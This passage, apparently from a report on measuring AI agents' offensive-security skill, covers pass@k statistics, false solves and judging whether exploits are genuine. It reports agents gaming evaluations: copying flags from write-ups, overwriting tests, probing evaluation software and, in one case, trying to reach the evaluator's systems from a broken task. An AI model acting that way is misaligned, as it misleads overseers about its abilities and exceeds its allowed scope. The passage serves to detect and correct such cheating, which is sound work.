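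Hariri and colleagues also object that pass@k has no exact formula for its variance, but Milletarì and Kundu provide one. Pass@k is still noisy on hard tasks, so evaluators who only want to know which model does better on a single attempt should use average accuracy. For those who care about persistent attackers, the noise is a reason to run more attempts, but not to replace pass@k with another metric.

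The Bayesian method could also estimate pass@k, but the starting assumption would affect the result much more. A task with no successes in ten attempts gets an estimated pass@1 of 8%, which distorts an average only slightly. Under the same assumption, its estimated pass@10 is 48%, almost all of which comes from the assumption rather than the data.

### Dividing 400 runs

Suppose evaluators can do 400 runs. The table shows the standard errors for different ways of dividing them, assuming the agent's chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 100%.

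| Tasks | Attempts per task | Standard error, tested tasks | Standard error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 2.0 points | 2.5 points |
| 200 | 2 | 2.0 points | 2.9 points |
| 100 | 4 | 2.0 points | 3.5 points |
| 40 | 10 | 2.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 20 | 20 | 2.0 points | 6.8 points |

To estimate pass@1 on new tasks, evaluators should use as many tasks as they can. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so its method allocated the budget to new questions until they ran out, then to different prompt wordings.

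One attempt per task isn't enough to estimate pass@2 or to separate luck in the attempts from differences between tasks. Two attempts per task make both possible and raise the standard error for new tasks only from 2.5 to 2.9 points. An evaluator who wants pass@5 needs several times five attempts per task, so 20 tasks with 20 attempts each may be the better choice despite the wide margin of error for new tasks. Good hacking tasks are also scarce, and an evaluator whose benchmark has only 40 would naturally make ten attempts at each.

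Tasks don't all need the same number of attempts. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) gives more attempts to tasks that the agent solves about half the time, because their results vary most. The ideal number for each task is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the agent's chance of solving it. If an agent has a 50% chance on 20 tasks and a 5% chance on another 20, the best split of 400 runs is about 14 attempts at each of the easier tasks and six at each of the harder ones. Compared with 10 attempts at every task, this lowers the variance of the average score on those tasks by 13%. Since p isn't known in advance, the method estimates it from a first round of runs. It reduced the variance by 13% to 34% on average, depending on the budget. For pass@k, the extra attempts should go to the harder tasks instead.

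*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses disagreements between repeated runs to calculate narrower intervals. On a programming benchmark with 1,100 outputs per model, its intervals were a median of 31% narrower than those from random sampling.

Evaluators can also stop early. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool that stops running a task, or a whole group of tasks, once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. It uses a hierarchical Bayesian model, so results on one task inform the estimates for others. In AISI's tests, the tool eliminated 57% to 97% of the planned runs, but the accompanying paper, *Knowing When to Stop*, reports that figure for a design with 200 items and ten runs of each. The reduction would probably be smaller for a smaller hacking benchmark. The tool also requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because a safety test may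 be meant to detect a single rare success.

### Unfinished runs

An attempt that runs out of budget is a failure and belongs in the denominator. Vidgen and colleagues, for example, count any attempt that exceeds 250 steps as a failure, because agents that got that far were typically stuck in a loop. An attempt is also a failure if the agent breaks its own machine.

If an outside fault ends an attempt and the evaluators can't rerun it, they may leave it out, provided the fault was unrelated to how the attempt was going. That condition is often in doubt. For example, a server that crashes after six hours removes only the slow attempts, which may be the ones most likely to fail.

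It is safer to publish the number of lost runs and calculate the score with and without them. With three solves, five failures and two lost runs, the success rate is 38% without the lost runs, 30% if both would have failed and 50% if both would have succeeded. One lost run can matter even when every other run succeeded. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in 11 runs, and a twelfth was lost. The lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 72% if evaluators leave out the lost run and 62% if they count it as a failure.

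Attempts still running at a deadline need different treatment. Suppose an evaluator starts ten attempts, and by the deadline three have solved the task, one has failed and six are still running. Counting only the finished attempts gives a solve rate of 75%, which is misleading if solves tend to finish sooner than failures. If all six unfinished attempts have run for at least eight hours, the evaluator can instead report how many of the ten solved the task within eight hours.

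## False solves and how retries multiply them

The formulas so far count every accepted attempt as a success, even a false solve such as a copied flag. False solves that are rare on a single attempt can still distort pass@k, because each retry is another chance for one to occur.

Evaluators often call this cheating, even if the model didn't intend to deceive anyone. Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), define it as exploiting a gap between what an evaluation task should measure and how it works in practice. Their definition accompanied CAISI's November 2025 audit of its own tests. CAISI's *Background* to the audit explains that the evaluator's intent matters, not the model's. A flag copied from a website isn't evidence of hacking skill, whether or not the model knew that copying was against the rules.

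### Ways to score without the exploit

An agent can guess the flag, recall it from training, find a published solution, or find the flag in the test environment. If the verifier checks for an effect instead of a flag, the agent may cause that effect by other means.

Guessing is hopeless against a long random flag. A 64-bit flag has $2^{64}$ possible values, so the chance that a million different guesses include the right one is

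$$\frac{10^6}{2^{64}} \approx 5 \times 10^{-14}$$

or about 5 in 10^14. A flag made of ordinary words is much weaker. If it joins three words, and the task's title and description suggest 20 candidates for each, there are only 8,000 combinations. A thousand different guesses would succeed one time in eight. The Parcel Desk flag, `flag{late-parcel-7c1e}`, falls in between. An agent that guessed both words would still have 65,536 possible endings to try, which is far too many for three submissions but manageable for a script with no limit.

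Agents often guess flags, but their guesses are almost never right. CAISI found that all 14 models in its *Cybench* logs guessed on at least one task, and some guessed in most of their attempts, but no guess was right. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) traced the origins of 1,056 flags that agents had recovered and found that only one was a lucky guess.

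Many benchmarks reuse contest tasks whose flags and write-ups are often online. A model may have seen them in training and recall them, and an agent with internet access can look them up during the test. In one of CAISI's examples, GPT-5 downloaded a write-up, found the flag in it and submitted it. Even if a task is newer than the model's training data, such an agent can look up the solution once somebody has published it.

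Leaks are usually mistakes by whoever prepared the test. CAISI discovered that agents had found a *Cybench* flag that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file.

The last type occurs on benchmarks such as *CVE-Bench*. In one task, the agent was supposed to use a particular flaw to make a server hang. GPT-4o instead flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding, and the verifier accepted the result. Flooding could also be used to attack a real website, but it requires no understanding of the flaw, so the result doesn't show that the model could exploit the flaw.

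### How false solves add up

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. On each attempt, an agent has a 50% chance of genuinely solving each of the first 50 tasks and no chance of genuinely solving the other 50. Every attempt also has a 0.5% chance of a false solve.

Assume that the attempts are independent, that these chances never change, and that each attempt ends as a genuine solve, a false solve or a failure. The evaluators credit the first attempt that the verifier accepts. If g is the chance of a genuine solve on one attempt and f is the chance of a false one, then for a single task

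$$\text{chance of credit within } k = 1-(1-g-f)^k$$

$$\text{chance of genuine credit within } k = \frac{g}{g+f}\left[1-(1-g-f)^k\right]$$

The table adds up these chances over the 100 tasks.

| Attempts per task | Credited tasks | Genuine | False | Share of credits that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 25.0 | 0.5 | 2% |
| 10 | 52.4 | 49.5 | 2.9 | 6% |
| 100 | 69.7 | 49.5 | 20.2 | 29% |
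| 1,000 | 99.7 | 49.5 | 50.2 | 50% |

After ten attempts, the agent has solved nearly all the tasks it can, but its score rises by another 17 tasks between 10 and 100 attempts. Practically all of these are false solves. The agent cannot do any of the hardest tasks, but someone who saw only the scores might conclude that more attempts help it solve them.

The false share is 29% if the evaluators judge each task by its first accepted attempt, and 28% if they count a task as genuinely solved when any of its 100 attempts was genuine.

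The more attempts an agent needs before its first solve of a task, the more likely that solve is to be false. The chance is 2% if the first solve comes on the first attempt and 84% if it comes on the tenth, because the agent almost always needs fewer attempts for tasks it can solve. Auditors who can't read every transcript should therefore start with the late solves.

Counting runs instead of tasks can make false solves look like a much smaller problem. If the evaluators made all 100 attempts at every task, they would record about 2,500 genuine solves and 50 false ones. Only 2% of successful runs would be false, but 28% of the credited tasks would have no genuine solve, because the genuine solves are concentrated on the same 50 tasks while the false ones are spread across all 100.

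The most important assumption is probably that false solves are equally likely on every task. If instead two of the impossible tasks have a loophole that the agent finds 12.5% of the time, and the other 48 have none, the average chance over the impossible tasks is still 0.5%, and about 2% of credits at k = 1 are still false. At k = 100, however, only about 5% are false, because the agent soon finds both loopholes and there are no others. A leaked file fits this second case because it affects only one task. Web searches are closer to the original example, since an agent could find a solution to almost any old contest task.

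### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

The same problem arises whenever a system keeps trying until an imperfect verifier accepts its answer. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies it in programming, where a false solve is a faulty program that passes its tests.

The study used HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues built for Codex, and MBPP, another set of simple programming problems. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem. The original tests served as the imperfect verifier. Much more thorough tests, from extended versions of the two benchmarks, showed which accepted programs really worked.

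Retries raise the chance that some program will pass, but they don't make the passing programs more reliable. If 80% of a weak model's programs that pass a problem's tests are correct, retrying until one passes will give a correct program at most 80% of the time on that problem, however many attempts the model gets. A strong model that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt would still be ahead. Stroebl and colleagues found that several weaker models couldn't catch up with GPT-4o for this reason. Among the programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were also more likely to be faulty.

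Across a whole benchmark, retries can make the accepted answers less reliable, as in the 100-task example. Stroebl and colleagues describe this with a simple model, using approximate values for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval:

- 58% of the problems are easy, and the model has an 87% chance of writing a correct program for each.
- The other 42% are hard, and its chance is 13%.
- The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the faulty ones.

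With these values, a program that passes on the first attempt is faulty 16% of the time. This rises to 42% if the first pass comes on the second attempt, and 58% if it comes on the third. Later attempts are no worse than the first, but after two failures the problem is probably a hard one, where most of the programs that pass are faulty.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematics. Human experts rechecked answers that an automatic verifier had accepted and found a higher share of wrong ones on problems where the model had needed more attempts.

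When accepting a faulty program does harm, stopping early may be best. Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for a faulty one. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models tested, even if computing was free.

These figures don't carry over directly to hacking, because a flag comparison rejects almost every wrong string, whereas the tests in this model accept a quarter of the faulty programs. Much of the effect also came from a subset of problems with poor tests. The false share rose steeply with more attempts for some models but only gradually for others, and the researchers couldn't explain why. The general argument still holds for any verifier that sometimes accepts false solves, including a flag comparison that accepts copied flags as well as captured ones.

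Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives exact formulas for this argument. The formula for genuine credit above is the simplest case. Iyengar also proves that false acceptances reduce genuine success by at most k times the average rate at which the verifier accepts wrong answers, so the loss is limited when k is small. If that rate is 0.5%, false acceptances over ten attempts reduce genuine success by at most 5 percentage points.

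On three programming benchmarks, Iyengar found that a faulty program was more likely to pass its tests if it came from a stronger model. This appears to conflict with the earlier paper, but both findings can be true. Suppose a weak model and a strong model each write 100 programs. The weak model writes 80 faulty programs, 10% of which pass, and the strong model writes 10 faulty programs, 30% of which pass. If every correct program passes, 8 of the weak model's 28 passing programs are faulty (29%), compared with 3 of the strong model's 93 (3%).

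Some researchers limit k to reduce false solves. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends values between 2 and 32, because a very large k gives flawed reasoning more chances to reach a right answer by luck. A limit helps, but no single limit is safe for every benchmark. In the 100-task example, 14% of the credits are already false at k = 32.

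### Lookups on Cybench

Hamin and Edelman's audit found that at least 0.3% of CAISI's *Cybench* logs contained a solve that relied on a flag or walkthrough from the internet. CAISI had built an AI tool to search its old transcripts, and people checked every successful case the tool reported. The figure is a lower bound because the tool may have missed some cases.

CAISI's chart shows three such cases for GPT-5, one for o3, and none for the older or weaker models. The average over all models therefore understates the rate for GPT-5. The logs came from tests CAISI ran for other purposes, with different numbers of attempts per model, so they aren't suited to ranking models by how often they cheat.

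Even a 0.3% false-solve rate could matter with many retries. On *Cybench*, o1 failed 22 of the 40 tasks on all ten attempts. Suppose an agent with the same record can't solve any of those 22. If each attempt had a 0.3% chance of a false solve, 100 attempts per task would add about six of the 22 to its score. These false solves would raise its pass@100 from 45% to about 59%.

Later audits found higher rates. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) cites an April 2026 audit by Stein, Brown and colleagues that found 16 false solves among 464 successful *Cybench* runs, or 3.4%. In those 16 runs, the agents had searched for public write-ups or overwritten tests. This rate isn't directly comparable with CAISI's 0.3%, whose denominator includes failed runs as well as successful ones.

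Kouremetis and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode report a much higher figure from their own audit. They gave 22 models one attempt at each of 23 medium-difficulty *Cybench* tasks. The models could search the web and were not told to avoid looking up solutions. An AI judge and a pattern-matching program examined every transcript, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. Of the 210 successful runs, 78 (37.1%) showed signs of cheating. All but one of the models had at least one run with such signs.

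That 37.1% probably overstates the share of false solves. The auditors flagged a run if the agent searched for the contest by name, even if it never found a solution. When they repeated the whole test with a strict warning against cheating, flagged successes fell from 78 to 11, but total successes fell only from 210 to 185. This suggests the agents could have solved many of the flagged tasks without cheating.

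The claim that cheating inflated some scores as much as fivefold is doubtful for the same reason. It is based on GPT-5.4's results. Without a warning, the model had ten successes, only two of them clean. With the strict warning, it had eight, seven of them clean. Its score of ten was therefore not far above what it could achieve without cheating, especially since Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four tasks by chance.

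Web access can raise scores on other contest benchmarks too. *CTFusion* (2026) reports that the agent D-CIPHER solved 12.59% of a benchmark of older contest tasks, while a version with web search solved 24.07%. The execution logs contained 71 cases of cheating. In 63 the agent copied the flag from an outside source, and in eight it followed a public write-up. Some of the improvement may have come from legitimate research, so the difference between the two scores does not directly measure false solves.

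### Loopholes and exposed flags

False solves were more common in CAISI's non-public version of *CVE-Bench*, which combines some of the original tasks with private ones. In at least 4.8% of the logs, a model had crashed the target by flooding it with traffic instead of exploiting the intended flaw. Several models found loopholes in the same few tasks out of 15. Retrying those tasks would produce many false solves but add few new tasks to the score, as with the two loopholes in the 100-task example.

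Milner and colleagues looked for flags that agents had obtained without any visible attack. They ran six recent models on 240 tasks from four benchmarks, including *Cybench*, and used AI judges to trace where each flag came from. Security researchers settled every case in which the flag first appeared in the agent's reasoning.

| Origin of the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An attack visible in the record | 770 | 72.9% |
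| Reasoning that a reviewer confirmed | 115 | 10.9% |
| The target, with no attack visible beforehand | 151 | 14.3% |
| Recall or an outside source | 17 | 1.6% |
| Guess, leak from the prompt or notes, or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

The last three rows make up the 16.2% of flags that Milner and colleagues call unsupported. The share was 8.6% on the most reliable of the four benchmarks and 31.0% on *Cybench*. Exposed flags were almost nine times as common as recalled and looked-up flags combined, so blocking internet access would have prevented only a small part of the unsupported total.

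Some of the 151 exposed flags may be legitimate solves. A command that prints the readable text in a program could be sensible analysis or a way to find a flag by accident, and on very easy tasks even a human reviewer can't always tell which. When researchers rechecked a tenth of the results without seeing the original verdicts, they agreed with 93.5% of the "genuine solve" verdicts but only 86.7% of the "exposed flag" verdicts.

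Of the 196 tasks where at least one model recovered the flag, 40.3% had some solves with a visible attack and some without. Only five tasks exposed their flag to all six models. Many false solves therefore depend on what the agent happens to do, and these are the ones that further attempts can add to a score.

### Attempts to break the rules

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) measures how often models try to break the rules, whether or not they succeed. An AI monitor checked the record of each run for actions that broke the rules or went outside the task's scope. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on known examples to estimate how many it missed, but the results are still lower bounds.

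The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports how often the models tried to break the rules. Every model did so in some runs.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to break the rules |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The models searched online for solutions, attacked systems outside the task and probed the evaluation software for the answer. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's ability and how often it did these things, and suggests that training methods matter more.

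These percentages don't show how many of the attempts worked, so they can't be used to correct a benchmark score. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has raised them. But even a small success rate would inflate scores over many retries. If one in 28 of GPT-5.4's rule-breaking attempts had produced an accepted flag, its chance of a false solve would have been 0.5% per run, the same as in the 100-task example.

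Broken tasks are especially risky because an agent can't solve them honestly. AISI once made a task impossible by misconfiguring it, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

Two agents in Milner and colleagues' study got credit for challenges even though network faults kept them from reaching a program or website they needed. DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the program it was supposed to run, so it called the challenge "well-known" and produced the flag from memory. Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach its target website, so it found the organisers' public write-up and copied the flag. Retrying such tasks without fixing the fault can add only false solves to the score.

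## Judging whether the exploit was genuine

A correct flag looks the same whether the Parcel Desk agent exploited the download page or copied the string from a write-up. To tell the two apart, evaluators can make the flag harder to get without an exploit, test the exploit itself, or read the record of the attempt.

### What a flag can prove

The simplest precaution is to generate a new random flag for every run. An old flag from a write-up or the model's training data will then fail, so a match shows that the agent got the flag from the current test environment. It doesn't show that the agent attacked anything, because the flag may have been in a file that anyone can read. An agent can also capture the new flag by following the steps in a published write-up.

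Evaluators can also put the flag where the agent's own permissions don't reach. Wang and colleagues do this differently for each of the three kinds of target in *ExploitGym*:

- In 520 tasks, the agent attacks ordinary programs, such as the video tool FFmpeg. The target runs with almost no permissions, and a separate helper with administrator rights can read the flag. The agent has to take control of the target and make it run the helper.
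- In 185 tasks, the agent attacks V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. V8's test program normally has commands for reading files and running other programs, which would give the flag away, so the researchers removed them.
- In 193 tasks, the agent attacks the Linux kernel. The flag is on a disk outside the agent's sandbox. Linux can let a process act as administrator within a restricted area, but such a process still can't open this disk.

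Wang and colleagues also left out programs that run scripts with access to files or system commands, because an agent could take those over without exploiting a memory flaw.

With this arrangement, a correct flag is strong evidence that the agent ran code it had no permission to run. The flag doesn't show which flaw the agent used, and one wrong file permission would make it worthless as evidence.

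### Testing the effect and the exploit

Some attacks change the target instead of revealing a secret, so evaluators have to look for the change. *ULYSSES* (Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes exploits for web applications and uses an independent program to check for eight effects. The agent must return random text that the researchers planted in a protected file to prove that it read the file. It must change a particular record to prove that it altered a database, and the checking program then looks up that record. To prove that it can run commands on the server, it must make the server connect to a listening program. The network blocks the agent's own machine from reaching that program, so the agent can't fake the connection.

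An effect on the target does not show how it was produced, so GPT-4o could get credit on *CVE-Bench* for flooding a server instead of exploiting the intended flaw.

Evaluators can link an attack to a particular flaw by trying it on a version of the program without that flaw. *CYBERBINGYM* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for 100 flaws in 53 open-source projects, drawing on an earlier benchmark, CyberGym. The agent gets the compiled program from before and after a security fix, without the source code, and must produce an input that crashes only the old version. The researchers test the input on hidden copies of both versions that include a sanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors and reports their type. The old version must fail in the expected way.

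This check rules out inputs that crash both versions, but the versions often differ by more than the security fix. The median difference is 1,003 changed lines across about 30 files. An input might crash only the old version because of another bug that the developers fixed at the same time. The sanitizer's report makes this less likely, since the other bug would have to cause the same type of failure.

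Crashing a program is also much easier than taking control of it, so Wijayadi and colleagues separately score whether the agent can capture a fresh, protected flag from a running copy of the old version.

| Agent | Valid crashes, out of 100 | Accepted exploits, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | 88 | 20 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 85 | 6 |
| Kimi Code with Kimi K3 | 64 | 0 |

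Evaluators can also replay the submitted exploit on a clean target without the agent. A successful replay shows that the exploit doesn't depend on something the agent did earlier, such as changing a setting on the server. Oke and colleagues have their system write each exploit as a standalone script, which they run again.

The target needs a new flag for the replay, or a script that prints the old one will pass. Evaluators should also ignore what the script reports about its own success. One sample script in *ULYSSES* reports success for any reply without the words "Unpickling failed!", so an unrelated error page would count. The connection from the server is much better evidence. Even a successful replay can't show where the exploit came from, because a copied exploit works as well as an original one.

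Reading the trajectory can fill some of these gaps. Wijayadi and colleagues check trajectories by hand and reject a correct flag if the agent accessed the test environment directly or used a command feature the target already had. Manual review takes time, and the result depends on the reviewer's judgement and on what the trajectory includes.

### ExploitGym's flag and judge

After an agent captures the flag in *ExploitGym*, an AI judge decides whether the attempt counts as a success. The judge receives the full trajectory, the task materials and all the files the agent made. It is supposed to reject exploits of a different flaw and copies of known public exploits.

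Many correct flags fail this second test. The table shows the results for all 898 tasks, with one two-hour attempt per task.

| Model | Flags captured | Successes | Successes as a share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 66.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 36.4% |
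| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 77.8% |

(Wang and colleagues print 56.7% for GPT-5.5, but 120 out of 210 is 57.1%.)

Claude Mythos Preview is 16 tasks ahead of GPT-5.5 if every flag counts, and 37 ahead if only exploits of the intended flaw count. Wang and colleagues read some of the rejected attempts and found that the agent had usually noticed a more useful flaw near the intended one and switched to it. In rarer cases, it decided that the intended flaw was unusable and searched the program for another, sometimes by fuzzing, which means running a program on many altered inputs to see which ones make it fail.

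All these attempts ran with the standard defences switched off. Wang and colleagues then reran the tasks that each model had solved, this time with the defences on. Claude Mythos Preview solved 45 of its 157 tasks again, and GPT-5.5 solved 21 of its 120. The original exploits were genuine, but most of the targets were easier to exploit than a protected system would be. The defences may not explain the whole drop, because an agent can fail a task on a second attempt even when nothing has changed.

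### How reliable the judges were

For most models, two judges, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, examined every attempt that captured a flag. To check the judges, two of the researchers independently labelled 59 such attempts and settled their disagreements. They left out one that neither could decide. Of the other 58, 30 had used the intended flaw and 28 had not.

Codex agreed with the researchers on all 58 verdicts and Claude Code on 56. Both times Claude Code was wrong, it accepted an exploit of an unrelated flaw. Codex's 58 correct verdicts are still compatible with an error rate of up to 5% (the one-sided 95% upper limit).

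The two judges agreed on 294 of 313 captured flags (93.9%), and human reviewers settled the other 19. If both judges made the same mistake on a flag, it would still count as agreement.

The 313 flags exclude those captured by Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, which make up the other 262 of the 575 in the table. Claude Code was the only judge of those 262. A second judge would have been especially useful for them, because one Anthropic system was judging the work of others.

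In the researchers' check, Claude Code wrongly accepted 2 of the 28 exploits of unrelated flaws, or 7%. At that rate, about five of Claude Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be mistakes. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be as high as 24% (the two-sided 95% upper limit). That would mean about 21 mistakes, leaving 136 successes, still more than GPT-5.5's 120. The use of a single judge therefore probably doesn't explain Claude Mythos Preview's lead, provided that the judge was about as accurate on that model's exploits as on the ones the researchers checked.

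Retries would make the judge's mistakes matter more. The judge wrongly accepted five of 898 attempts, or about 0.6%, which is slightly higher than the false-solve rate that badly distorted pass@100 in the earlier 100-task example.

### Does an unintended route count?

Wang and colleagues give several reasons for counting only exploits of the intended flaw. Real programs often contain several flaws, and some are much easier to exploit than the one the task is about. An agent may already know about flaws in an old version of the software. Comparisons between agents are also cleaner if they all have to exploit the same flaw. Finally, a company may want to know how dangerous a particular flaw is, which an exploit of a different flaw doesn't show.

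On the other hand, an attacker doesn't care which flaw works. An agent that finds and exploits a different flaw on its own has arguably done something harder than exploiting one the evaluators pointed out. Wang and colleagues agree that these unintended exploits are an important sign of capability, but leave them out of the main score.

CyberBinGym's exploit score counts exploits that use a flaw other than the intended one. In one task, Codex used the security fix for Ghostscript, a program that processes documents, to find a flaw that let it read memory it shouldn't have. It concluded that this flaw wouldn't give it control of the program, so it examined how Ghostscript sends pages to printers, found a second flaw there and used that to capture the flag. Wijayadi and colleagues accepted the exploit, but *ExploitGym*'s rules would have excluded it if the first flaw had been the intended one.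 In two of the 20 tasks that Codex exploited, it never produced a valid crash for the original flaw.

Exploiting an unintended flaw is therefore a false solve only if the task was meant to test a particular flaw. It is still much better evidence of hacking skill than a leaked flag, because the agent did break in. The most useful report gives both counts, as Wang and colleagues do. A reader worried about attackers can start with the 226 flags, and a reader interested in how well agents exploit known flaws can use the 157 successes.

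### Zero Energy has no intended path

Some newer tests have no intended solution to compare with the agent's. In Irregular's FrontierCyber suite, the model gets a goal that the evaluators can verify and has to attack real products with no planted flaws. On the easy challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 14% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 63%.

In AISI's similar Zero Energy range, the agent starts on a machine with network access but no login details and must obtain an administrator's password hash. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design and found no complete route to the hash, although the outlet takes that detail from another publication's summary.

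Both Astra models found routes anyway. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes AISI as saying that it had not intentionally placed these attack paths for the models to find. Under *ExploitGym*'s rule, no attempt on this range could score. AISI instead judged success by whether the models reached the goal, which is the only sensible choice when the evaluators don't know a solution.

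The misconfigured router is harder to classify. Help Net Security explains that it let an agent fake connections from inside the network and so skip the first stage, which was to break into the outward-facing machines. Diario TI adds that AISI's checks had missed the error.

The runs seem valid even though the models benefited from a mistake in the test environment. Real networks also have misconfigured routers, and exploiting one is ordinary hacking. The mistake also didn't reveal the password hash. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run, so if it faced the same router, access to the internal services was not enough to solve the range.

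AISI seems right to have kept the successes but described the models as having started from "assumed compromise", a security term for a test that begins after an intruder has got in. The results are good evidence that the models can get from inside such a network to the administrator's password hash, but not that they could have broken in from outside. Mathur reports that AISI will fix the error and test the next version from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

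The case also suggests judging other unplanned shortcuts by how much of the task remains after the agent takes one. The router shortcut skipped only the first stage, while a flag in a forgotten configuration file lets the agent skip the whole task.

### Luck, blind search and memory

A genuine exploit can depend on luck. Suppose an exploit has to guess 12 bits of a memory address that changes each time the program starts. There are $2^{12}$ = 4,096 possibilities, so the exploit works one time in 4,096 and otherwise crashes the program. If the agent can restart the program and try again, its chance of at least one success in 4,096 tries is

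$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{4096}\right)^{4096} \approx 63\%$$

Guessing the address at one try per second takes 68 minutes, which fits within *ExploitGym*'s two-hour limit. The exploit should count because the agent also needs a real flaw to turn the right guess into control of the program. A guessed flag should not count, since guessing it requires no flaw.

Wang and colleagues found that some agents do use such methods, getting past shuffled addresses by trying many values for the unknown bits. On one protected program in CyberBinGym, Codex connected repeatedly until an exploit of this type worked. Another program was protected by a secret value, which Codex couldn't work out one byte at a time because the value changed with every connection, making earlier guesses useless.

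Testing an unreliable exploit can take many replays. A single replay would reject the one-in-4,096 exploit 99.98% of the time, and evaluators would need to allow about 12,300 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it work. They should also publish the number of tries, because someone would probably notice thousands of crashes on a company's server.

An agent may also find a correct exploit by blind trial, without understanding the flaw. Tests of the flag, the effect and the replay would all accept this exploit, and usually they should, because human researchers also find many flaws by fuzzing and the resulting exploits are no less dangerous. But blind search often isn't enough, since a crash is only the start of an exploit. Codex used the fuzzer AFL on 34 CyberBinGym tasks and exploited only six. Evaluators who want to test understanding could change the program slightly and see whether the agent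 can adapt its exploit.

Wang and colleagues don't count exploits that are already public. Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026), however, in *Big Enough to Break Out*, let an agent use one after finding the matching weakness in the target, as a professional tester would. Their rule suits a test of whether the agent can break into a machine with known flaws, but it wouldn't suit a test of whether the agent can write a new exploit, because someone else would already have done the hardest part.

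The record of a run will show whether an agent downloaded an exploit, but one remembered from training may look just like original work. Dates can help distinguish the two. In one *ExploitGym* task, GPT-5.4 exploited a V8 flaw first reported in October 2025, after the model's training data ended. For older flaws, evaluators can only look for signs of recall. Wijayadi and colleagues rebuilt the programs, removed identifying names, and saw no such signs in the records they inspected, but none of this rules out memory. Lovelace and colleagues say they can't rule it out for their own targets either, which all have public walkthroughs.

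### Partial credit

If only the flag counts, an agent that completes most of a long attack scores the same as one that never starts. Some researchers therefore give credit for milestones, such as finding a password or opening a command line on the target. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) take this approach with DeepRed, a benchmark of ten vulnerable machines. They split the public write-up for each machine into milestones, and an agent's score is the share it reaches.

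To find out whether people could apply these milestones consistently, the researchers collected 60 trajectories and had two of four human raters score each one. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often two raters agreed and $p_e$ is how often they would have agreed by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The average across pairs of raters was 0.78, and Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure for the whole group, was 0.82. The milestones therefore seem to have been reasonably clear.

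Human scoring took several hours per trajectory at first and just under an hour with practice, so the researchers had one language model summarise each trajectory and another score the summary. Of the 12 combinations of models they tried, the best had an average kappa of 0.72 with the human raters, not far below the humans' agreement with each other. This figure may be slightly inflated, because they chose the best combination using the same ratings. The scoring model can't give credit for evidence that the summary leaves out or distorts, and every combination in which Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries had a negative kappa, meaning agreement was worse than chance.

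With this method, the best of ten models reached 35% of the milestones. Those models are now old, but partial credit showed differences between them that flags couldn't have shown, since no agent had captured a final flag in the preliminary tests.

Milestones from a single write-up can be unfair to an agent that finds another route. For example, an agent that gets administrator access without first recovering a user's password may miss a milestone because it was more efficient. Al-Kaswan and colleagues recommend a separate list for each known route, although they didn't see this problem in the runs they scored by hand. Lovelace and colleagues prepare their lists from at least two independent walkthroughs and accept other valid routes. They also require command output or other direct evidence for every milestone, so an agent gets no credit for just claiming to have reached it.

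CTFJudge grades the quality of the work instead of the distance covered. Shao, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, have a language model compare a summary of the agent's trajectory, T, with a summary of an expert's solution, G. The model gives marks for six factors: understanding the flaw, gathering information, planning the attack, technical accuracy, efficiency and adaptability. The overall score is a weighted average of these marks:

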